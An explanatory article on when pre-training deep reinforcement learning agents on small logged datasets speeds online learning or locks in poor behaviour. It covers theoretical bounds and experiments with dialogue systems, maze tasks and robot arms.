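# Starting deep reinforcement learning from a small batch of logged data: when it speeds learning and when it locks in poor behaviour

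## What does it mean to start a deep reinforcement learning agent from logged data?

In deep reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn reward, and stores what it learns in neural networks. Such agents usually need a great many trials, and on a physical robot or in a clinic every trial takes time and may do harm. Often a record of earlier interactions exists because a person or an older program has been doing the job. Starting an agent from logged data means training its networks on that record before it acts for itself, or at least letting it learn from the record once it starts acting. The agent may then need far fewer trials of its own, but it may also gain nothing, or end up worse than an agent that began with random weights.

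### States, actions and values

In the pole-balancing task from Riedmiller's *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (2005), a program must keep a pole upright. Ten times a second, it reads the state, which here is the pole's angle and angular velocity, and picks one of three actions: push left, push right or don't push. The environment then moves to a next state and returns a single number, the reward. The reward could be 1 for every tenth of a second that the pole stays up. The state, action, reward and next state from one step form a transition. An episode is a complete run from a starting state to an end, which here comes when the pole falls or time runs out.

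A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with an accurate Q-function for its policy can improve that policy simply by picking the action with the highest value. The trouble is that the return lies in the future when the agent acts. The temporal-difference update gets round this by using the current estimate for the next state in place of everything still to come. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement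 Learning without Exploration*, write it as

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))]

where s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the action the policy would take there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one update moves the estimate.

Suppose the current estimate for pushing left in some state is 2. The agent pushes left, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state where the estimate for its next action is 5. With γ = 0.9, this transition implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α = 0.1, the update moves the old estimate a tenth of the way there, to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 2.35. A second pass over the same transition gives about 2.67, and if the 5 stays fixed, further passes bring the estimate ever closer to 5.5. Repetition therefore gets more out of a single transition, but if the estimate of 5 is wrong, it also carries that error into the estimate for pushing left.

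### Actor, critic and replay buffer

An agent with three possible pushes can compare their values and take the best. A robot arm can apply any torque within a range, so its agent cannot compare every action. Agents for such tasks usually have two networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a), and the actor takes in a state and outputs an action. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with high estimated values, so the actor also learns to act on the critic's errors.

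Most of these agents keep their transitions in a replay buffer and repeatedly draw random samples from it. The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates per new environment step. Training on a log involves no new steps, so nothing in the procedure limits the number of updates.

The buffer also lets the agent learn from experience that another policy collected. The update above takes the reward and the next state from the record but the action at s′ from the agent's current policy, so the formula is the same whichever policy chose the logged action. Algorithms with this property are called "off-policy" and can in principle learn from data that any policy collected. In practice, the critic's values can be badly wrong for actions that are not in the data, which Fujimoto and colleagues call extrapolation error.

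People often confuse two meanings of "batch". In "batch reinforcement learning", it means the whole fixed dataset. Elsewhere in deep learning, it means the small random sample used for a single gradient update, properly called a mini-batch. Mini-batches of 256 transitions are common, so a log of 300 transitions is barely bigger than one of them.

### From the log to online learning

The usual pipeline starts with a log of actions chosen by a behaviour policy, which may be a person, a program or a mixture of these. Pre-training fits the agent's networks to the log without any new interaction, and online fine-tuning then continues training on interactions the agent gathers itself. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, write the two training stages as formulas. An offline algorithm turns the logged dataset D into a first policy, π₀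 = A_off(D). An online algorithm with access to the environment M turns that into a final policy after N rounds, π_N = A_on(M, D, π₀). The second formula includes D because fine-tuning may keep using the log, though some methods discard it.

The simplest kind of pre-training is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy the logged actions. Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues start their agents this way in *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They minimise the squared distance between the actor's action and the teacher's, then train a critic to estimate the returns of the copied policy. Offline reinforcement learning instead tries to find a policy better than the one that produced the log, usually while keeping the actor close to the logged actions or keeping the estimated values of other actions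 low.

Three things can pass from the log to the online stage: the data, the policy and the critic. Carrying over the data means putting logged transitions into the online replay buffer. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) compares four options: loading the entire log, keeping the log in a separate buffer and sampling from both, loading only the part used in offline training, and loading nothing. Carrying over the policy doesn't require reinforcement learning on the log. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) starts from a policy trained by supervised learning, such as a robot controller trained on a broad set of recordings, and skips the full offline procedure because it can be hard to get right.

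The critic guides every later change to the actor, although it takes no actions. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues warn that a badly initialised critic can cause a large drop in performance, however good the copied policy was.

Whether it is better to keep the log or the pre-trained agent depends on the task. Li and colleagues compared a method that keeps only the log with one that keeps the pre-trained agent and discards the log. Keeping the agent worked much better on a maze task, but keeping the log worked better on a task in which a simulated hand moves an object. Both logs were far larger than a few hundred transitions, so these results don't show which method would work better with a small log.

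### Early work

Training reinforcement learning agents on recorded outside experience predates deep learning. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, introduced experience replay and tested it on a simulated agent that gathered food in a grid world while enemies chased it. Some versions of the agent also replayed two "taught lessons", complete plays that Lin recorded by taking the agent's place. These lessons made a negligible difference on the easier version of the task. On the harder version, they sped up learning but left final performance about the same. Demonstrations had a larger effect on a robot that Lin had worked on earlier. Without them, the robot failed to learn to dock with its battery charger, because docking required a collision and it had quickly learned to avoid obstacles. After one demonstration it could learn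 the task, and after four it learned rapidly.

Lin also saw a danger in replaying the same experience too often. If an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time, but the agent has just recorded a case without the penalty, repeated training on that record will teach it that the action is harmless. To limit this, Lin's agents replayed each taught lesson with a probability that fell from 0.5 to 0.1 as learning went on.

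Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, studied fitted Q iteration, which learns from a fixed log by solving a series of ordinary regression problems. The first round fits a function to the immediate rewards. Each later round fits a new function to the reward plus γ times the best value that the previous function gives for the next state, so it accounts for rewards one step further ahead. Ernst and colleagues mainly used decision trees for the fitting, while Riedmiller used a small neural network. Neural networks updated after each step typically needed tens of thousands of episodes, which Riedmiller attributed to weight changes for one state unpredictably altering the values of other states. Refitting to all the stored transitions together constrains those other values.

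With 50 episodes of random pushes, about 300 transitions, in 23 of 50 runs the network learned a policy that balanced the pole for the full 300 seconds in every test. With 200 episodes, about 1,200 transitions, all 50 runs succeeded. The task had only two state variables and three actions, so the same may not hold for a walking robot.

On two further tasks, Riedmiller used the current policy to gather more episodes and added them to the stored data. Researchers use the term "growing-batch learning" for this alternation between collecting data and training, and Fujimoto and colleagues put most modern off-policy deep reinforcement learning in that category. Online fine-tuning also belongs there, and differs only in that someone else collected the first batch.

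### How much is "a few hundred interactions"?

A count of logged interactions is ambiguous unless one says whether an interaction is a transition or an episode. In the standard simulated locomotion tasks, where a jointed body learns to hop or run, an episode can last 1,000 steps. A log of 300 transitions from a competent runner would cover less than a third of one episode, while the same number from a clumsy runner may cover a dozen short episodes that each end in a fall. If each interaction is instead a whole episode, 300 recorded dialogues with ten agent turns each contain 3,000 decisions, and many more if the agent chooses its replies word by word.

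The experiments of Ernst and colleagues show how far the two counts can drift apart. In one task a point moved left or right along a line, and 300 episodes came to just 2,010 transitions. In another, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, and 1,000 episodes of random driving came to 58,090 transitions. In all that driving the car reached the top properly only 18 times, or about once in 3,200 transitions. At that rate a log of 300 transitions would most likely contain no success at all, and a log of 300 episodes would contain about five. (That is a calculation from their totals; they did not run it.)

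Riedmiller preferred to count control steps, because the number of episodes depends heavily on how long the designer allows an episode to run. Steps also convert directly into machine time, so at ten steps a second, 1,200 transitions of pole balancing take two minutes. The episode count is still useful because it shows how many separate starts the log contains. Neighbouring steps in a run resemble each other, so 300 steps from one run usually cover fewer different states than 300 steps spread over 50 runs. A useful description of a small log includes both counts and how often the reward that matters appears.

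### What counts as a benefit, and compared with what?

Researchers who study transfer, the use of earlier learning on a new task, have long argued over how to measure a head start. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists several measures, of which three matter most here: performance at the first online step (the gain is called a "jumpstart"), the number of interactions needed to reach a set score, and final performance. The first doesn't measure any of the learning that follows. The second depends on which score is chosen. The third requires knowing when learning has finished and doesn't account for how long it took.

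Two invented learning curves show how the choice of measure can change which agent looks better. Agent A, pre-trained on a log, scores 40 out of 100 at its first online step, reaches 50 after 4,000 interactions and levels off at 65. Agent B, trained from scratch, begins at 5, reaches 50 after 15,000 interactions and 70 after 25,000, and levels off at 90. A starts higher and reaches 50 sooner, but it never reaches 70, so raising the threshold to 70 favours B. B also has the better final performance. A is the better choice for a budget of 10,000 interactions, and B is better for a budget of 100,000.

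Agent A may be a case of lock-in, meaning that its early data or early training still limits it at a point when an agent trained from scratch would have done better.

None of the three measures would detect a collapse just after A goes online, but Li and colleagues define one that does, called stability. It is the agent's lowest score during fine-tuning minus a baseline, which is either the pre-trained policy's score or the average score in the log, whichever is higher. They also define plasticity, the agent's highest score during fine-tuning minus its lowest. If the log averages 30 and A drops from 40 to 15 before climbing to a best score of 65, its stability is −25 and its plasticity is 50. Adding both to the baseline gives the best score, 40 − 25 + 50 = 65. That dip alone could make a pre-trained agent unacceptable if it must serve real customers from the first day.

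The log's average reward is also a useful yardstick. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) studies a simpler problem, in which each action brings an immediate reward and does not lead to a new state. It measures a learner against both the best available action and the mean reward in the log, since a learner can easily beat that mean and still be far from the best it could do.

Comparing a pre-trained agent with one trained from scratch on an empty buffer shows whether the log and the pre-training help when taken together, but not whether the pre-training itself contributes. Testing that requires a comparison with an agent that also starts from random weights but has the same log in its replay buffer. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) developed such an agent, called RLPD, in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. It draws half of each mini-batch from the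 log and half from new experience. Li and colleagues describe it as pre-training followed by a reset of every weight.

This second baseline has to be strong. Ball and colleagues found that a standard algorithm with the log added did worse on a set of maze tasks than a method with pre-training, while their improved version, still without pre-training, beat earlier results. Those logs hold around a million transitions each. With a few hundred, the gap could be larger or smaller, but a weak baseline would still make pre-training look better than it is. Both agents should also have the same network size and update-to-data ratio, and be run enough times to separate a real effect from luck.

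A fair comparison also depends on which interactions are counted. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that no single method is best in all environments, and it counts the interactions used to choose which candidate to fine-tune as part of the online budget. Taylor and Stone distinguish studies that count the learner's earlier training from studies that leave it out. Leaving it out is reasonable if the log already exists. If engineers still have to collect 300 transitions for the purpose, the agent that starts from scratch should get 300 extra interactions.

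## How much can a few hundred interactions teach an agent in principle?

In the hardest tasks, a few hundred episodes guarantee almost nothing. Theorists have proved this for idealised tasks with S states and A actions, in which every episode lasts H steps (the horizon) and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards are not discounted, so the best possible return is H. The shortfall is the expected return of a comparison policy minus that of the learner. Most of the results concern the worst case, and many real tasks are much easier. An upper bound limits the shortfall in every task of this type. A lower bound means that, for any learner, there is at least one task in which the shortfall is at least that large.

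### Copying the logged actions

Behavioural cloning is the simplest case, because the learner ignores rewards. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analysed a learner with T complete episodes from a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The learner copies that action wherever the log contains it and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. Its expected shortfall against the demonstrator is at most of order

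min{H, H²S/T}.

The proof first bounds the chance of facing a state that the log lacks. If the demonstrator enters a state with probability p at some step, T episodes all miss it at that step with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance that a state is reached but missing from the log, p(1 − p)^T, is small for every p, because common states are usually in the log and rare states are seldom reached. Summing over all S states gives a chance of at most 4S/(9T) of facing a missing state at any one step. In the worst case, one wrong action loses all the remaining reward, which can be as much as H. This can happen at any of the H steps, so the shortfall is at most H² × 4S/(9T).

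With H = 50, S = 100 and T = 300, H²S/T is about 833. No policy earns more than 50, so no shortfall can exceed 50. The guarantee is therefore uninformative until T exceeds about HS = 5,000 episodes, or 2,200 if one keeps the factor of 4/9. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 5, a tenth of the maximum return, takes about 22,000 episodes even with that factor. T counts whole episodes of 50 steps, so a log of 300 transitions would hold only six.

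The example also shows how mistakes build up. With 300 episodes, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar state is at most about 15% per step. At 15%, the learner meets its first one after about seven steps on average, with more than 40 steps left in the episode.

In the worst case, no other method does much better. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a task in which the demonstrator's action always leads to a fresh random state and any other action ends all further reward. Nearly every state has a probability of only 1/(T + 1) of being drawn, so each has more than a one-in-three chance of never appearing at a given step in any of the T logged episodes. A learner that reaches a state missing from the log at that step can only guess the demonstrator's action. The shortfall is again of order min{H, H²S/T}, even for a learner that can ask the demonstrator for the right action throughout its T episodes.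 *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives later lower bounds for such learners.

Real tasks usually have structure that these worst-case bounds don't assume. The bounds allow for tasks in which nothing learned about one state applies to another, or even to the same state at a later step. In pole balancing, a pole leaning by 3 degrees needs much the same push as one leaning by 3.1 degrees, and a neural network can use that similarity. The task has infinitely many states, so a bound proportional to S is useless, yet 200 episodes were enough for Riedmiller's network.

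Mistakes are also often recoverable. If a wrong action in the example loses at most two steps' worth of reward, the shortfall is at most about 50 × 0.15 × 2 = 15, and 300 episodes guarantee a decent policy. Knowing the environment's dynamics also helps. For a learner that knows exactly how actions change the state, for instance from an accurate simulator, Rajaraman and colleagues proved a bound of order min{H√(S/T), H^1.5·S/T}. This is about 29 in the example, so the bound is now informative if we ignore an unspecified constant.

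All these bounds compare the learner with the demonstrator, so a perfect copy of a poor demonstrator has no shortfall but is still a poor policy. To do better than the demonstrator, the learner has to use the rewards, and the log has to contain better actions than the demonstrator's usual ones.

### Coverage and the concentrability coefficient

Theorists measure whether a log contains the right actions with the concentrability coefficient. Write d^π_h(s, a) for the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. If π* is an optimal policy and μ is the behaviour policy, the coefficient is

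C* = max over h, s, a of d^π*_h(s, a) / d^μ_h(s, a).

C* is the largest factor by which the behaviour policy does something less often than the optimal policy does. It is 1 if the behaviour policy is optimal, and infinite if the optimal policy needs an action that the behaviour policy never takes.

Suppose the optimal policy makes a certain turn in 10% of episodes and the behaviour policy makes it in 0.5%. If no other ratio between the two policies is larger, C* is 20. A log of 300 episodes contains the turn 1.5 times on average and has a 22% chance of missing it entirely. C* depends on the behaviour policy rather than the particular episodes logged, so a small log can lack an important action even when C* is finite.

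Older guarantees for offline reinforcement learning required the log to cover whatever any policy might do. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) credits pessimism with relaxing this requirement. A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate of an action's value when it has little data on that action, so it needs good coverage of only one good policy. The review *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) emphasises that the guarantees still depend largely on the quality and quantity of the data.

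### Why a mixture of old and new data may not help

*Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studies how much a good behaviour policy helps a learner that can also explore. The learner can run a reference policy μ, look up μ's action probabilities or play any policy of its own. It has no fixed log, and every episode it plays counts towards its total, including those played with μ.

An agent can run μ and apply pessimistic offline learning to the results. Xie and colleagues proved that this finds a policy within ε of optimal after about H³SC*/ε² episodes, if ε is small enough and one ignores logarithmic factors. The agent can instead ignore μ and explore from scratch, which takes about H³SA/ε² episodes. The only difference between the formulas is that the first has C* where the second has A, so with ten actions and C* = 4, running μ takes about 40% as many episodes.

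Xie and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a mixture of the two can beat the better one by at most constant or logarithmic factors, because every learner needs at least on the order of H³S·min{C*, A}/ε² episodes. Their hard tasks consist of H × S separate guessing games, each with A actions. The best action is always among the first K, where K is the smaller of C* and A, and μ picks among those K at random. The learner can use μ to identify the K candidates but not the best of them, so it still has to try all K many times, which running μ already does.

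These formulas apply to enormous amounts of data, so they cannot predict what 300 transitions will do. The lower bound covers values of ε up to 1/12. At that accuracy, with H = 50, S = 100 and C* = 4, it comes to 7.2 billion episodes, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The upper bound takes its simple form only when ε is below H^−2.5, which here is about 0.00006 on a scale that runs to 50. The hard task does show, however, that a policy can rule out most actions and still leave nearly all of the learning to be done.

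### When a mixture does help

The negative result assumes that the reference policy covers everything an optimal policy does, so exploration has no gaps to fill. It also assumes that data from the reference policy take as much effort to collect as any other data, whereas an existing log has already been collected.

Xie and colleagues also relaxed the coverage assumption. If μ is reliable only in the early part of each episode, the learner can follow it for that part and explore the remaining steps. Suppose there are ten actions and μ is reliable for the first 45 of 50 steps, with a coefficient of 2 over those steps. Ignoring constants, their bound is then less than a fifth of the bound for exploring from scratch.

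Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, allowed gaps anywhere and gave the learner a fixed log. They define a partial coefficient, C*(σ), which leaves out a fraction σ of the optimal policy's visits and takes the largest ratio among the rest. With T logged and N online episodes, their method gets within ε of optimal if, up to constants and logarithms,

T + N ≥ H³S·C*(σ)/ε² and N ≥ H³SA·min{Hσ, 1}/ε².

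Suppose H = 50, A = 10, and the log misses a fraction σ = 0.1% of the optimal policy's visits but covers the rest with a coefficient of 2. Offline learning alone has no guarantee, because C* is infinite. With online learning added, the agent requires a twentieth as many online episodes as it would when exploring from scratch, as long as the log contains three times as many episodes as the agent gathers online. The saving disappears once σ reaches 1/H, which here is 2%, or an average of one missed step per episode. The theorem also requires both T and N to exceed a threshold that grows with H, S, A and C*(σ), and Li, Zhan and colleagues concede that this threshold is fairly large. A log of a few hundred episodes would probably fall below it in all but tiny tasks.

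Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, counted only the online episodes a learner needs when it already has a log. In their example, the learner moves from a starting state to one of two others, chooses among three actions there, and stops. In one of these states the actions are so similar that telling them apart takes about 1/ε² samples of each, but the log already has enough. In the other state a handful of tries would reveal the best action, but the log contains only one of the three. For ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, a learner with only the log can fall short of the best policy by 0.1, and a learner without the log needs about 10,000 online episodes. A learner that combines the log with online episodes needs only about 1,600. To save those 8,400 or so episodes, the log must hold at least that many samples, far more than a few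 hundred interactions.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's method works for tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, including tasks with finitely many states. It explores the regions missing from the log. They require more coverage than Li, Zhan and colleagues do, because they want the learner to be able to certify its final policy. In return, even a learner given a useless log needs almost no more interactions than one exploring from scratch.

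In *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the gain is mainly in computation. The algorithm, Hy-Q, repeatedly fits a Q-function to the logged and new data together, then acts greedily on it. A small example shows why the new data matter. From state A, going left leads to state B, where both actions give a reward of 1. Going right leads to state C, where only one of the two actions does. The log covers only A and B. A learner can see that B and C are equally valuable if it acts well, so it may choose C without knowing which action there gives the reward. Because the log has no data from C, the learner has to visit C a few times to correct this mistake.

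Song and colleagues proved that such corrections are enough if the log covers a good policy, the task has a suitable low-dimensional structure, and the Q-functions available to the learner can represent every update exactly. Under these assumptions, Hy-Q needs only ordinary regression, while known methods that use only logged data or only online data need much harder computations. The proof requires about as much logged data as online data, so with a log of a few hundred transitions, the guarantee applies only to a short online phase. In their test on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Hy-Q learned nearly ten times faster than an online method built for exploration, but its log held 100,000 transitions.

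### How long a small log stays useful

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, derived a formula that puts a rough price on a small log. With T logged and N online episodes, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

1/√(T/C + N),

and they proved a lower bound of the same order. A logged episode is therefore worth about 1/C of an online one. Their C differs from the C* above. It measures how much harder it is to estimate the optimal policy's return from the log than the behaviour policy's own return, and it is never less than 1.

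With 300 logged episodes and the best case, C = 1, the formula gives a shortfall after 100 online episodes that is half what it would be without the log. After 10,000 online episodes, the shortfall is only 1.5% smaller. With C = 10, the log counts as 30 online episodes and reduces the shortfall by 12% after 100 online episodes and by 0.15% after 10,000. By this account, a small log helps early but makes little difference once the learner has much more online data.

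Huang and colleagues also found that the best log depends on the goal. It should cover the optimal policy if the goal is a good final policy, but the poor policies if the goal is high reward during learning, because the agent then has less need to try them itself. A record of failures can therefore be valuable for an agent that serves real customers while it learns.

The length of the online phase also affects how the agent should treat actions that the log barely covers. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this in tasks with a single state. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over 200 logged trials and another 0.5 over two trials. At a typical confidence setting, the paper's formula for the margin of error gives a range of about 0.50 to 0.70 for the first action and from below 0 to above 1 for the second. A pessimistic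 agent compares the lower ends and takes the first action, which is sensible if there are only a few rounds to play. An optimistic agent compares the upper ends and tries the second, which earns more reward over a long run if that action turns out to be better. The paper's algorithm moves from pessimism towards optimism and does nearly as well as the better of the two at any point.

These methods all keep the logged data. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, studied an agent that keeps only a pre-trained critic. They proved that, in the worst case, even a critic that is close to correct everywhere doesn't reduce the number of online episodes needed if the target accuracy is finer than the critic's error. The same critic can be nearly right for a family of tasks with different best policies, so the agent can't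 tell from it which task it faces.

The critic can again reduce the number of online episodes needed if its errors are easy to spot. Li and Zhang assume that each of its values is either exactly right or wrong by at least β, and that no policy has a probability above ρ of encountering a wrong value at any step. The bound on online episodes then falls to a fraction ε/β + ρ of the bound for learning from scratch. With ε = 0.5, β = 5 and ρ = 0.05, that is 15%. A critic trained on a few hundred transitions is unlikely to satisfy these assumptions, since it will probably have errors of all sizes in most states.

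### What the theory leaves out

The theory can understate the value of a small log because it compares the log with online learners that explore systematically, whereas most deep reinforcement learning agents explore by adding randomness to their actions. If a task gives no reward until the agent has made ten correct choices in a row, each from ten options, random play succeeds about once in ten billion episodes. One logged success contains the whole sequence, yet under the formula of Huang and colleagues it would count as at most one online episode.

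The theory can also overstate that value because its learners fit their data perfectly, either by keeping tables or by solving each regression exactly over a set of functions known to contain the answer. A deep network instead takes many small gradient steps from random weights and may settle on a poor fit. These bounds also do not show how well it will generalise from 300 transitions to states it has never seen.

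The bounds also don't depend on how often the agent reuses its data. They are the same whether an agent makes one pass over 300 transitions or a thousand. In practice, those two agents can start online learning with very different weights, and the theorems don't account for the effect of bad starting weights.

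## When has pre-training on a small dataset sped up learning?

A few recorded examples can save an agent thousands of online interactions if it would otherwise rarely find a reward. The clearest cases come from dialogue systems and robot arms, with logs ranging from one demonstration to about two thousand dialogues. Not all of these gains come from pre-training on the logs. In some studies the examples guide the agent's exploration instead, and in others much of the ability comes from a large model already trained on other data.

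### Dialogue systems

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user with a job such as booking a table. It must choose what to say or do at every turn, but usually learns only at the end whether the conversation succeeded. *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning* (Williams and Zweig, 2016) describes a system that places phone calls to people in a company directory. At each turn, a small recurrent network with a memory of the conversation so far picked one of 14 action templates. Hand-written code blocked actions that made no sense yet, such as placing a call before the user had named anyone. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

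Williams and Zweig found that pre-training a network on a few example dialogues sped up learning on average and made the results vary less from run to run. They wrote 21 dialogues, averaging seven turns each, and trained the network to copy 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 of them, so even the largest set contained only about 70 decisions. Each network was then trained by reinforcement learning on up to 10,000 dialogues with a simulated user. In some runs without examples, the network hadn't learned certain necessary sequences of actions by the end. Williams and Zweig report these results as learning curves and don't count the dialogues that pre-training saved.

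Copying alone left the network with much to learn. Trained on one dialogue, it correctly predicted 70% of the turns in dialogues it had not seen. Trained on 20, it predicted over 90% of turns but got only about half of the dialogues entirely right. This is roughly as expected, since seven turns at 90% accuracy each would all be right 48% of the time.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because the examples also constrained everything the agent learned later. After each reinforcement learning update, the program checked whether the network still reproduced all the examples, and retrained it on them if not. This is reasonable when the designers wrote every example and regard them all as correct, but it would be a bad idea with a log full of mistakes.

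In *Policy Networks with Two-Stage Training for Dialogue Systems*, Fatemi, El Asri and colleagues (2016) measured how much pre-training sped up learning. Their system recommended restaurants, chose among 11 actions and had 30 turns to satisfy the user. The log contained 2,118 dialogues between real users and a similar system. Without pre-training, their actor-critic agent needed about 6,000 simulated dialogues to converge. Batch pre-training (reinforcement learning on the log alone) reduced this to about 5,000. When they trained the actor to copy the logged actions before batch pre-training, the agent needed about 3,000.

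Copying probably helped more because it gives the actor a target at every logged turn, whereas batch reinforcement learning has to infer which turns were good from the outcome of the whole dialogue. The saving of 3,000 online dialogues would shrink to about 900 if someone had to collect the 2,118 logged dialogues specifically for pre-training.

A human expert also rated all 2,118 logged dialogues from 0 to 3, and Fatemi and colleagues repeated the pre-training with only the 706 that received a 3. The agent converged about as fast as it had with the full log. Fatemi and colleagues explain that many of the system's choices in the lower-rated dialogues were still appropriate. One bad turn can spoil a dialogue, but the actor learns from each turn separately, so the other turns remain useful examples. The result also suggests that 706 good dialogues were enough for the whole benefit, although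 the expert had to rate the full log to find them.

Fatemi and colleagues built the simulated user from the same dialogues, so the log matched the agent's online experience unusually well. The saving with real users could therefore be smaller.

Larger logs have helped with much larger sets of actions. In *Learning Dialog Policies from Weak Demonstrations*, Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and Cohen (2020) trained agents to plan a trip around a city, with 300 possible actions at each turn. After 2.5 million steps, deep Q-learning without demonstrations satisfied the user in 12% of dialogues. They then trained "expert" networks on recorded dialogues, used these to fill part of the agent's replay buffer, and penalised the agent for actions the expert would not have taken. This raised the success rate to between 85% and 92%.

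Even a crude expert trained on 11,456 dialogues from other booking tasks raised success from 12% with deep Q-learning alone to 85%. The expert predicted only whether the next reply should ask for information, give it or do something else. However, 12% is a weak baseline. Proximal policy optimisation, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 63% without any demonstrations, so the data helped less than the comparison with deep Q-learning suggests.

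### Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning

An agent can also benefit from a pre-trained policy without inheriting its weights. In the method that Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, developed, a guide policy acts at the start of each episode and then hands over to the policy in training. It works as follows:

1. Pre-train a guide policy on the log and measure how many steps it typically takes to finish the task.
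2. Let the guide act for most of those steps, let the learner finish the episode, and train the learner on the result.
3. Once the two together score well enough, hand over a little earlier.
4. Repeat until the learner acts from the very first step.

The earlier task rewards only ten correct choices in a row, each from ten options, so random play almost never succeeds. Suppose the log yields a guide that makes each choice correctly 80% of the time. The guide completes the task in only 11% of episodes, but it gets through the first nine choices in 13% of them, and the learner then has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the last. The learner's first success therefore takes about 75 episodes. If one success is enough for it to master a choice, learning all ten, from last to first, takes about 330 episodes. The learner ends up with a policy that always succeeds, far better than its guide.

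Uchendu and colleagues proved a general version of this. In the worst case, an agent that relies on simple random exploration needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The number grows only polynomially if the agent has a guide that reaches the states an optimal policy visits, even if the guide chooses the wrong actions there. This condition is weaker than the one based on the concentrability coefficient C*, which also requires the data to contain the right actions.

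Their experiments test how small the log can be. In simulated tasks, a four-legged robot walked to a goal in a maze, and a robot hand turned a pen or opened a door. The table shows average scores after a million online steps, with 100 being about expert level. Agents in both columns started with implicit Q-learning, an offline method that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the log. The agents in the last column also used the guide.

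| Logged transitions | Task | Pre-training and fine-tuning | With a guide policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Pen | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| 100 | Door | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | Pen | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| 1,000 | Small maze | 0.2 | 15.6 |
| 1,000 | Medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | Small maze | 55.5 | 71.7 |
| 10,000 | Medium maze | 0.1 | 16.7 |
| 100,000 | Medium maze | 32.8 | 86.7 |
| 100,000 | Large maze | 2.6 | 36.3 |
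| 1,000,000 | Medium maze | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| 1,000,000 | Large maze | 62.4 | 62.9 |

With 100 transitions, only the pen task shows much learning, and the difference between the two columns is well within the variation between runs. Another offline method, conservative Q-learning, did better than both on the pen task, scoring 31 points from 100 transitions and 55 from 1,000. In the mazes, the guide made the biggest difference with 10,000 to 100,000 transitions and almost no difference with a million. These experiments don't include an agent that starts without a log, so they can't show whether 100 transitions are better than none.

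Twenty complete demonstrations helped much more. In two other simulated tasks, an arm had to lift objects using camera images and received a reward only for a successful lift. In the task where the arm could lift any object, a policy trained to imitate 20 demonstrations succeeded in 19% of attempts. With that policy as its guide, an agent reached 91% within 100,000 online steps. The same learning algorithm stayed at 0% when it had no guide but had the 20 demonstrations in its replay buffer. With 200 demonstrations, both versions reached 92%, so the guide no longer affected the final result.

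On the harder task of lifting one particular object, the success rate with 20 demonstrations was 5% from copying, 29% from the replay buffer alone and 54% with the guide. Each figure averages only three runs, but the comparison is strong because the agent without the guide also had the log.

Uchendu and colleagues also compared a learner that starts from random weights with one that starts from a copy of the guide's networks. Both used the guide for the early steps of each episode. With 10,000 transitions from the small maze, the learner with random weights scored 72 and the copy scored 57. With 100,000 transitions from the medium maze, the scores were 87 and 22. The copy did better with a million transitions from the large maze, scoring 72 against 63. So a guide trained on logged data can be useful for the early steps of an episode even when its weights are a worse starting point than random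 ones.

A guide could also make learning slower than random exploration. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of one that stands still in a maze.

### Robots that learn from one to ten demonstrations

Since then, researchers have trained physical robots from a single demonstration. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught robot arms six tasks, including inserting a USB plug, hanging a spoon on a hook and opening a drawer. The robots received a reward only when they succeeded. The demonstration for inserting a power plug had 99 steps, so the log held about 100 transitions.

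Their method, AutoSERL, continually compares the gripper's position with the demonstrated path. If the gripper strays more than two centimetres, a motion planner moves it to a nearby point on the path, but never backwards along it. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the system backs it away and replays part of the demonstration. These interventions stop permanently once the robot completes the task in an episode with fewer than ten of them.

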